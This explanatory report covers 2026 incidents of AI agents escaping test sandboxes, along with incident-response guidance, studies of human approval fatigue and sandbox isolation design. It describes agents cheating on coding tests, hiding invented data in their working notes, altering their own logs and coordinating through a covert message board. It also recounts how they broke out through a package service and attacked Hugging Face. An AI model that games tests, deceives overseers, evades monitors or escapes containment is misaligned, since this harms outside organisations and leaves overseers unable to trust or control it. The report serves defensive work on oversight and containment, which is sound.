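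Instructions to stop seem to work better when the software acts on them. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving agents a working way to stop helped more than strict wording did. In the standard set-up, the prompt told the agent to stop if a test was wrong, but the harness made it complete a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

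Zhong and colleagues also tried limiting access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents did worse on the solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the agents from editing them without hurting performance, but the agents could still use the other tricks. Hiding the tests was clearly more reliable than strict wording on the SWE-bench tasks, while a better prompt was enough for GPT-5 on the short problems.

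These experiments used models from 2025 and measured cheating on programming tests, which is much milder than breaking into a stranger's computer. Instructions also had uneven effects on newer models. OpenAI's confirmation policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than GPT-6 Astra, and clearer instructions about scope reduced but did not end Astra's attacks in AISI's simulation. Because the effect varies so much by model and task, Zhong and colleagues recommend that developers test different wordings before deploying an agent.

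### Procedures for staff

Laboratories use procedures to make sure that somebody has checked the network and that somebody knows whom to call when something goes wrong, which an agent's prompt can't do.

Since the July incidents, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Before each evaluation, the tester should check that the sandbox has no outside connection except the one to the model. Every prompt should include a scope statement, and a monitor should end any run that goes beyond it. The practices apply to partners that run cybersecurity tests with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, not to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Anthropic resumed outside testing under these terms and says it also follows them internally.

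An agreement of this kind must also settle who is responsible for each check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners. They also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which limits what even a good incident plan can do.

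Staff can at least rehearse the plan. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped and have lost access to its systems. The drill should involve agents working together, because OpenAI's agents did far more as a group than tests of single agents would have suggested. It should also reveal any agent that agrees to stop but can still use its tools.

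### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on such procedures, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The title says "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

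The guidance has ten practices in five stages. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten, and the examples below for the last four stages come from that summary.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and its staff | Least privilege, limits on network access, clear instructions about scope; drills and severity scores |
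| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. checking and securing the monitors | A defined boundary for each agent; logs that agents can't alter |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. containing and shutting down the activity | Records of rejected tool calls; a pause for similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | A replay of the incident against the new controls; a written record of the remaining risk |
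| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. notifying government; 10. informing the public | Notice to outsiders whose systems an agent entered; voluntary reports of near misses |

Only one of the ten items under the first practice covers written instructions for the agent. Most of the others are engineering measures, such as single-use machines and a monitored gateway for network traffic. The agencies also advise organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The guidance is a written rule for staff, but in much of it the agencies tell them to build safeguards that don't rely on rules.

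NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The policies can be implicit, and the incident doesn't have to affect any outsider. An agent that secretly switched off its own monitor could cause an incident even if it did nothing else. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Anthropic's live internet connection would probably have qualified as a near miss if somebody had noticed it before any agent misused it.

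The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A laboratory that relied on the press release might not count a breakout that harmed nobody. The guidance's definition is more useful for prevention. For example, an early report of the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another in May might have prompted somebody to investigate.

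"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection. If the sales manager's agent deleted customer records because it misread "tidy", that could be a control incident. If it deleted them because an attacker had planted a sentence in one of them, the agencies would not treat it as primarily one. The distinction matters much less to the company that lost its records, but it helps investigators look for the right cause, since a laboratory may need to retrain a model in the first case and block an attacker in the second.

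The recovery stage deals with a weakness in OpenAI's response to the July outage. Agents soon got out again through a different flaw. Replaying the earlier incident would have shown that the old route was closed but would not have revealed the new one. Some of the other recommended steps would probably have helped more, such as investigating similar agents for involvement and agreeing in advance on the signs of an incident. Agreeing on the signs might have helped OpenAI's staff see what the message board meant.

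### Outsiders and identity records

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises NIST's guidance for leaving out the organisations that agents harm. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says about half of the actions reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience.

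The agencies advise laboratories to notify affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report problems, but they give outsiders little advice on protecting themselves. They note that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents, but Hugging Face was not running the agents that attacked it.

He also objects that the guidance names four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network) but leaves out identity records, which show the account or access token that performed an action. The system that receives a request creates these records, so they can provide evidence that the agent did not write. This criticism seems fair, and identity records matter most to a company whose own database an agent has entered. Elsewhere, though, the guidance recommends credential management as part of preparation, and ExecutiveGov reports that it refers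 to a separate government report on protecting identity tokens.

Late notification makes the gap worse. TechRadar reports that companies typically keep such logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent opened the Medicare files, which would leave six days to find the evidence under a 90-day policy. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and such logs would have been deleted by then. Mitiga's co-founder, who works in the security business, may benefit from this concern, but a company can check its own retention period without buying anything.

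### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has proposed a more demanding procedure, the safety case, for its own training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. An employee who might tick a box marked "no internet access" on a checklist would have to show in a safety case why the claim is true, for example with the results of a network test.

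OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

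卜 describes the procedure in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team sets out its case for alignment training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team then looks for holes in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

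The dissenting report is sensible because a team that wants its run to go ahead may overlook weak evidence. Each leader also has a veto, so one who is worried doesn't have to persuade the others. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in continuing. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check a safety case, which could help if the auditors are independent and can report what they find.

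The training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set period. This part of the procedure doesn't rely on anybody's judgement at the time, so the run still pauses if an employee doesn't respond because they are asleep or don't recognise the danger.

### When nothing enforces the procedure

The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which both believed that the test machines were offline, shows how little a written rule can achieve by itself. A signed agreement saying that the machines were offline would only have repeated their mistake, as the agents' prompts did.

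A rule that required an action would have been more likely to work. For example, it could have required someone to try to reach an outside website from each test machine before the first run and record the result. This check would probably have exposed the connection, but Anthropic and Irregular might each have assumed that the other had done it. Testers often repeat an evaluation hundreds or thousands of times, so one missed check could affect every run.

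Anthropic admits that it needed several layers of defence but relied largely on how the environment was configured. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout goes further, arguing that instructions and policies "cannot compensate for weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure". This slightly overstates the case, because a note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in every restart, even though the connection was still open. But Anthropic could write that note only because it already knew what had gone wrong.

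Written procedures can also go out of date, as AISI's risk assessment for internet access did. The American guidance recommends a risk assessment before runs begin and lets one assessment cover several runs. This saves work, but a shared assessment could go out of date in the same way unless using a more capable model automatically triggers a new one.

Software can enforce some of these procedures. For example, a harness could block a run until the network test has passed, so a forgotten check would delay the run instead of exposing an outsider. Anthropic is building such controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its policy requires. Somebody still has to design the check properly, but staff don't have to remember it every time.

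Legal pressure may make some of the voluntary rules harder to ignore. National Law Review expects the American guidance to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and expects the guidance's definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If that happens, a laboratory that skipped a recommended check might have to explain why in court, though usually only after its agent had harmed somebody.

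## How well do people catch misuse?

Many procedures leave the final decision to a person, who can approve an agent's action beforehand or review the record afterwards. Approval can prevent harm, but it interrupts the work, and the person may see only one line of text. A reviewer can see the whole run and take longer over it, but the action has already happened, so the reviewer can only limit the damage, warn the victims and help prevent a repeat.

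### How approval becomes a habit

Anthropic designed its programming agent, Claude Code, to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the share at 97 per cent and announced that an automatic check would replace most of the requests.

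Approving requests easily becomes a habit. A programmer may get dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work. Nearly all are harmless, so approving is nearly always right, and each harmless request gives the programmer more reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Refusing also stops the agent immediately, while a mistaken approval often does no harm that the programmer can see.

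Many users reduce the number of permission requests or turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent allowed every command and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

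A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, takes the 93 per cent approval rate to mean that many approvals are not meaningful reviews. That may well be true, but showing it requires evidence of what people do when a request is dangerous.

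### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic tested this in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that they were taking part in a coding study and being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

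Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report randomising when the command appeared, so the testers who got past 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

About 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have trusted the agent or assumed that nothing in a paid study could do harm. People might be more careful with their own code, but real misuse is often harder to spot than the command in the study. Anthropic notes that an overeager agent's action tends to look like reasonable problem-solving, taken further than the user authorised.

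Anthropic used the study to promote its automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so it had a reason to want people to score low. However, the testers did not know what the study measured, so the result is much more useful than a survey asking people how carefully they read.

The study also suggests that a tired approver adds little as a backup to the automatic check. The check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those. A second human approver would not have helped much either, since two people who each catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands would together catch about 25 per cent if they made their mistakes independently.

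Anthropic also studied real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose how to work, and those with riskier tasks may have preferred to approve each action themselves. Both figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such harm is in ordinary sessions.

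### From approving to watching

Experienced users tend to interrupt agents more often than new users do, but they also let more sessions run without approving each action. In an Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with around 10 sessions of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

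Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That's probably a better use of attention, because someone who follows the whole session can notice a pattern that no single request would reveal. But people also interrupt an agent to give ordinary feedback, so the figures don't show that experienced users catch more misuse. Stepping in after a command has run is also too late if that command deleted a customer database.

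### What makes an approval informative

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern design rather than safety, but the high rate indicates that users are reading the plans.

A plan arrives once and describes the whole task, so a user can compare it with what they wanted. A permission request usually covers one small step and may show only the text of a command. A company can make approval more like reviewing a plan by asking for it rarely and only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses the automatic check for all his coding because he doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". When Claude reviews other people's code for him, he switches back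 and checks each review himself.

The request also has to show the real effect. If the harness holds the delete command from the sales manager's agent and displays it as database code, the manager has to work out which customers it covers. A more useful request might read:

> This will permanently delete 3,140 customers, including 212 with active contracts. You asked the agent to merge duplicates and correct misspelt names. There is no backup. Delete these customers?

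The harness should get those numbers from the database, not from the agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic check because the agent might justify an action persuasively but wrongly, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. A busy manager could easily believe the same claim.

In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval request showing only the job's name might have looked right to the user. Including the job's owner would have let the user see whether it belonged to a colleague.

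The person also needs time to check. The harness can hold the action until somebody answers and treat silence as a refusal. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automatic reply as approval, which shows why silence and canned answers shouldn't count as consent. An agent that needs an answer at midnight may do nothing until morning, which is another reason to ask only about actions that can't be undone.

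The support for this advice is mostly indirect, because Anthropic's experiment did not vary the number of requests independently or compare different wordings. Anthropic does follow part of the advice by recommending that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even as it makes the automatic check the default.

### How long discovery and notification took

Once an agent has misused a tool, the harm can continue until somebody notices. The known delays in 2026 ranged from days to months, but they don't all measure the same thing.

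| Case | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the January break-in | About seven months | From the action to Anthropic's discovery |
| Anthropic, the false police tip | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | From the action to Anthropic's discovery |
| Anthropic, the false police tip | 9 days (28 September to 7 October) | From discovery to notifying the police |
| Anthropic, the three incidents reported in July | 3 days (24 to 27 July) | From discovery to notifying those affected |
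| OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | From first entry to finding that its own agents were responsible |
| OpenAI, use of exposed access keys | 10 days (from 15 May) | From the action to OpenAI's discovery |
| OpenAI, rogue instructions in an agent's working notes | 22 days (18 July to 9 August) | From the action to OpenAI's discovery |
| OpenAI, the Australian Medicare files | 84 days | From the breach to notifying Australia |
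| Google, Gemini's breach of three companies | Roughly four months | From the breach to Google's confirmation |

The police tip is the clearest case because we know both when Anthropic discovered it and when the police were told. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports the department's statement that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the agent submitted it, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew. The department called the delay "unacceptable". In Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), a spokesman for the US Federal Trade Commission said that companies must disclose such incidents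 immediately and that this was "not optional".

A duty to notify would shorten only the nine days. To shorten the other 72 days, Anthropic would have had to look at the right transcripts sooner. In July, it notified, or tried to notify, those affected by its first three incidents within three days of finding the incidents, so it can act quickly once it knows about a problem.

The Australian and Google figures are harder to interpret. Both come from the TechRadar article by Mitiga's co-founder, which doesn't give the date when either laboratory discovered the breach. OpenAI may have found the Medicare case late, or found it early and waited to tell Australia. Google's figure runs until the breach was confirmed, so somebody may have suspected it well before then.

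The figures of 10 and 22 days for OpenAI's delays come from six incident reports it published in September, summarised in Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. At the same time, OpenAI introduced a procedure meant to let it report incidents before it fully understands their cause or has decided on a remedy. This could speed up disclosure, but only of incidents that someone has already found.

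### Why reviewers find things late

Before August, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for the rest it generally used automatic tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is good at finding common problems but often misses rare ones. If a reviewer checks a random fraction *s* of all transcripts, the chance of missing all *k* bad ones is (1 − *s*)^*k*. Anthropic's July search found six bad runs among 141,006. A random 1 per cent sample would have had a 94 per cent chance of missing all six. The sample would have had to cover about 39 per cent of the transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise what the agent had done.

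The record can also mislead a reviewer. On long tasks, an agent writes summaries of its work to continue from later. OpenAI found that some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had used these summaries to tell themselves to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. One agent that had failed to find some historical data proposed to invent plausible values and to tell the user only if asked. OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A user who read only the finished report would probably not notice the invented values.

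In the Hugging Face attack, agents interfered with the evidence more directly. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes METR and Redwood Research's finding that the agents made a large effort to alter the logs of their own actions. They did this mainly to trick the test's automatic scorer into accepting their answers, but a human reviewer who relied on those logs could also be misled about what had happened.

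### Warnings that people dismissed

In other cases, people saw a warning and decided it wasn't serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Staff traced the activity to agents using their improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent use the board and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission.

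OpenAI missed another chance to recognise the problem during the outage of 4 July. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, the day after another alert.

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The decision of 27 June may have looked better at the time than it does now. OpenAI's staff presumably also saw alerts that turned out to be harmless, and it's hard to say how careless they were without knowing how many of those there were. Still, these agents had already found a way to move through the network, and pausing a test usually does far less harm than letting a break-in continue.

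Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments. Faults arrived faster than staff could deal with them, and reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false alarms. Dismissing a valid flag can do more damage than approving one bad command, because the environment stays in use and may reward cheating many times before anyone reviews it again.

Anthropic has not published how many valid flags its reviewers dismissed, so nobody outside the company can calculate their error rate. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make the flags more accurate. It needs to do both because stricter criteria alone would give reviewers more cases to investigate, and they were already falling behind.

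The work of reviewing cases is probably growing. OpenAI and Anthropic are already investigating tens of thousands, and Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the total could rise well beyond that. Many may be minor, since the total includes failed attempts and some tests in which the companies deliberately tried to provoke misbehaviour, and most cases are not known to have caused real-world harm. But someone has to determine which ones are serious. At half an hour each, 20,000 cases would occupy about five people full time for a year.

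### What the successful people had

People caught some misuse in 2026. In AISI's case, an open-source maintainer refused the malicious code, a member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment, and security staff stopped the tests on the fourth day of unsanctioned activity. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems three days after the attack's peak ended, when OpenAI still did not know its own agents were involved. Users of Claude Code also sometimes catch misuse. Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real actions that went too far, some from sessions where an employee had refused permission.

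The maintainer was in a much better position to catch misuse than someone clicking through permission requests. The code came from strangers, so there was no reason to assume it was safe. A maintainer also knows the project and is responsible for what goes into it. Refusing the code had little downside for the maintainer, and doing nothing would also have kept it out. Someone else had publicly challenged the submission, which gave the maintainer another reason to look closely. A Claude Code user, by contrast, chose the agent and wants the task finished, and refusing a request delays their own work.

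Staff at AISI and OpenAI each had an alert and could have stopped a test. AISI's alert concerned data leaving a machine, which is a fairly concrete sign that something has gone wrong. At OpenAI, the message board may have looked like an internal oddity to anyone who didn't know that agents had already reached the internet. The on-call staff might have made a different decision if they had known what the other team saw in May.

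These successes may make maintainers seem better at catching malicious code than they are, because a maintainer who accepts it may never find out. They would also be hard to repeat on a large scale. If agents sent the same maintainer a hundred plausible submissions a day, each submission would get less attention, and the maintainer would be in much the same position as the testers who had already seen 50 requests.

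## How can a test environment be isolated?

People usually catch misuse after an agent has reached something outside its test. Isolation should keep the agent from getting that far by cutting it off from every system the test doesn't need. No single barrier can do this, because an agent might get out through the machine it runs on, a network connection or something it shares with other agents.

### What a sandbox shares with its host

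Every sandbox runs on a physical computer, called the host, and shares some of the host's software or hardware. The less it shares, the fewer flaws an agent can use to escape. On 1 July, ten days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk comparing several ways of running an agent's commands. The technology news site The Stack summarised the talk.

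The simplest way is to run the agent's commands as an ordinary program on the host. This is fast, but the program calls the host's kernel directly, the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. If the program exploits a flaw in the kernel, it can take over the machine.

A container hides other programs, files and networks from the program inside it, caps that program's memory and processor time, and can block some of its requests to the kernel. But all containers on a host share the same kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container. gVisor, an open-source tool developed at Google, intercepts many of a container's requests before they reach the kernel, so an attacker may have to defeat gVisor and then the kernel.

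A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. OpenAI chose a stripped-down kind called a microVM. An agent that takes over the kernel inside a microVM still doesn't control the host. It would also have to find a flaw in the virtualisation software, which creates the virtual machine and imitates devices such as its disk and network card. Bhardwaj said this makes escape substantially harder but not impossible.

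According to OpenAI's technical report, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their test sandbox on 9 July. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls refused the connection. It got out only after finding a flaw in the one service it could still reach, which supplied software packages. The Stack had concluded from OpenAI's first disclosures that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem, because the agents had left through the package service. The later report complicates that conclusion because it shows that an inner layer of isolation also failed.

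### Closing the network

A virtual machine protects the host but doesn't block a connection that testers leave open. Anthropic's practices for outside testers therefore start from a sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox should allow only one outside connection, to the model's application programming interface (API), which a harness uses to send text to the model and get its replies.

Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so an administrator has to list each permitted connection. If the administrator forgets one, a test that needs it won't work. Forgetting an entry in a list of forbidden connections would instead leave a way out that might go unnoticed.

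The connection to the model requires a key, which Anthropic wants testers to keep outside the sandbox. They can do this with an external relay that adds the key to each request and forwards it to the model. The agent never sees the key, so it can't use it elsewhere or pass it to another agent.

Even a single permitted connection can give an agent more access than intended. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) explains that permission to connect covers everything at the destination, not just the operation a company expects the agent to perform there. For example, if a model's API offers web search, an agent in a closed sandbox could use that feature to reach the web, so testers have to switch it off.

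OpenAI's package service had the same weakness. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents didn't need access to the service and could have asked a person or another agent to put packages in a read-only location. That approach seems right for a fixed exercise, where testers can predict most of the software an agent will want. It would work less well for thousands of varied training tasks, and a person who fetched hundreds of packages a day might soon approve them as automatically as Claude Code's users approve commands.

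Keirstead also pointed out that high-security tests often use a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. An agent has to send text to its model and get text back, so a diode can't be used on that connection. A diode would work if the model also ran inside the isolated area, but outside testers usually don't have a copy of the model.

### Keeping separate runs apart

OpenAI gave each run its own container, but its agents still worked together through a message board. They didn't need to exploit any flaw to build it, because many of the containers used the same credential for the package service, and agents could write files there as well as download them.

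After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages in the same service. They were running on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Training may therefore have taught the model to look for such a channel, though OpenAI's account doesn't establish this.

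Giving each run separate storage removes the channel itself. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the files it needs. When the run ends, the testers save the records somewhere the agent can't change them, then delete the copy. Runs can still share material such as software packages, as long as no agent can write to it. With separate storage and a closed network, the agent that found 14 Hugging Face credentials could not have posted them for the other agents.

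Some tests examine how agents work as a team, so the agents need a way to communicate. Testers can give each team its own storage, which lets teammates share information but keeps one team's discoveries from reaching the next.

### A second sandbox around the first

Any of these layers, even the stronger ones, can fail if it is misconfigured. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, studied what Anthropic's models do when that happens by building 26 sandboxes, each with a misconfiguration or an easily found flaw. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, these included containers, gVisor and virtual machines.

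ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes a test that used two sandboxes. The agent received a routine maintenance task in the first, and something outside that sandbox, such as a file or a credential, would help it finish. The task did not authorise the agent to leave. If it left, it landed in a second, hardened sandbox with no access to the real world.

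Across more than 1,700 scenarios, the four newest models looked or tried to look outside the test environment in 21 to 32 per cent of cases. They misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* notes that some tasks were impossible to finish from inside and that messages in the scenarios urged the agent to search everywhere or to hurry, so testers should expect much lower rates in ordinary work. Still, the results suggest that testers can't count on an agent to stay inside the environment when it has a way out.

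Describing the sandbox and its rules in the prompt reduced these attempts by 68 to 96 per cent, depending on the model. Giving the agent a tool to report flaws to the people who run the sandbox also helped, by 7 to 33 percentage points. But according to 杨, Anthropic doesn't regard such measures as a substitute for configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

A second sandbox helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each sandbox fails in one run out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail in about one run out of a million. If both depend on the same virtualisation software, one flaw could open both, and the joint rate could be close to one in 1,000. After its incident, OpenAI similarly concluded that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. Testers could build the two sandboxes with different software and have different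 people configure them.

### Checks before a run

Anthropic asks testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. The test has to run from inside, because the settings show only how the sandbox is supposed to work. The test can be an ordinary program on the agent's machine that tries to reach outside systems by name, by numerical address and through every service the sandbox offers. Only the connection to the model should work. Testers have to repeat the test whenever they add a service.

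This check will find an open connection but not an unknown flaw in a permitted one. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses, first by examining the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. Testers should instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the trial closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

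One of Anthropic's trials shows why those precautions matter. Futurism reports that Claude Mythos Preview, in a test of whether it could escape its sandbox, reached the internet through a system that was meant to connect to only a few services. The researcher found out from an unexpected e-mail. The model had also posted about its exploits on several public websites without being asked. A trial without internet access could have revealed the flaw in the sandbox while preventing those posts.

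A short trial can easily miss a flaw that a long evaluation will expose, so Anthropic advises testing at length. A trial should find more flaws per attempt than the evaluation, because the model is looking for a way out instead of working on another task. But if a trial finds no flaws, that result applies only to the model tested. According to ETV Bharat, Kaviani told Wired that models will keep finding unknown flaws even as companies strengthen their systems.

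Closing the network can make a task impossible. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent searched for a solution for a long time and eventually tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Anthropic asks only that a task be solvable "in principle". A stricter check would be to have a colleague, or a script with the answer, complete the task from inside the closed sandbox.

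A task can also become impossible halfway through. The early Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a duplicate network address, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. A check before the run would probably have missed this, so the harness could instead check every few minutes that the target still responds and end the run if it doesn't.

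### How the Australian guide and OpenAI's plan differ

Anthropic wrote its practices for organisations that test its unreleased models, so they mostly cover how to configure and check a sandbox. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency for cyber security and signals intelligence, addressed its guide, *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November 2026), mainly to the senior leaders who authorise such tests. The guide covers higher-risk tests, such as those in which agents can use credentials and networks or run with reduced safeguards. It defines a testing harness to include the monitoring, procedures and infrastructure around an agent as well as its software.

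ASD advises organisations to begin with threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse each tool, permission or connection. For OpenAI's package service, this would have meant asking what else an agent could do with a service that accepts files and reaches the internet. ASD also advises operators to test their emergency shutdown and not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In July, ASD (2026) had already recommended several overlapping layers of control for agents in general.

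Anthropic advises keeping the key to the model away from the agent, while ASD recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. Both make sense, because the agent never needs the key to the model but may need a login to one of the exercise's targets.

OpenAI's plan covers its whole research infrastructure, which its agents had also attacked. The plan includes limits on networks and access, several layers of confinement for running code, regular automated security tests and better monitoring. Regular tests suit a company whose infrastructure keeps changing, because a service added between evaluations can open a new route out of the test environment. An outside tester that builds a sandbox for a single project may only need a check before each evaluation.

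Anthropic has also strengthened its own systems. It moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and is having unreleased models attack its virtualisation software to find flaws. It searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and, among the tests that ran in its own sandbox software, found none in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach an outside resource. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. This is encouraging, but the result comes from Anthropic's own automated search, and an earlier search of that kind missed an incident.

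### A security exercise with these layers

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a small company's network. She builds an imaginary freight firm with a web server, a mail server and a customer database full of invented records, where she hides the flag. She gives the firm a domain name ending in ".test", which nobody can register, so it can't lead to a real business.

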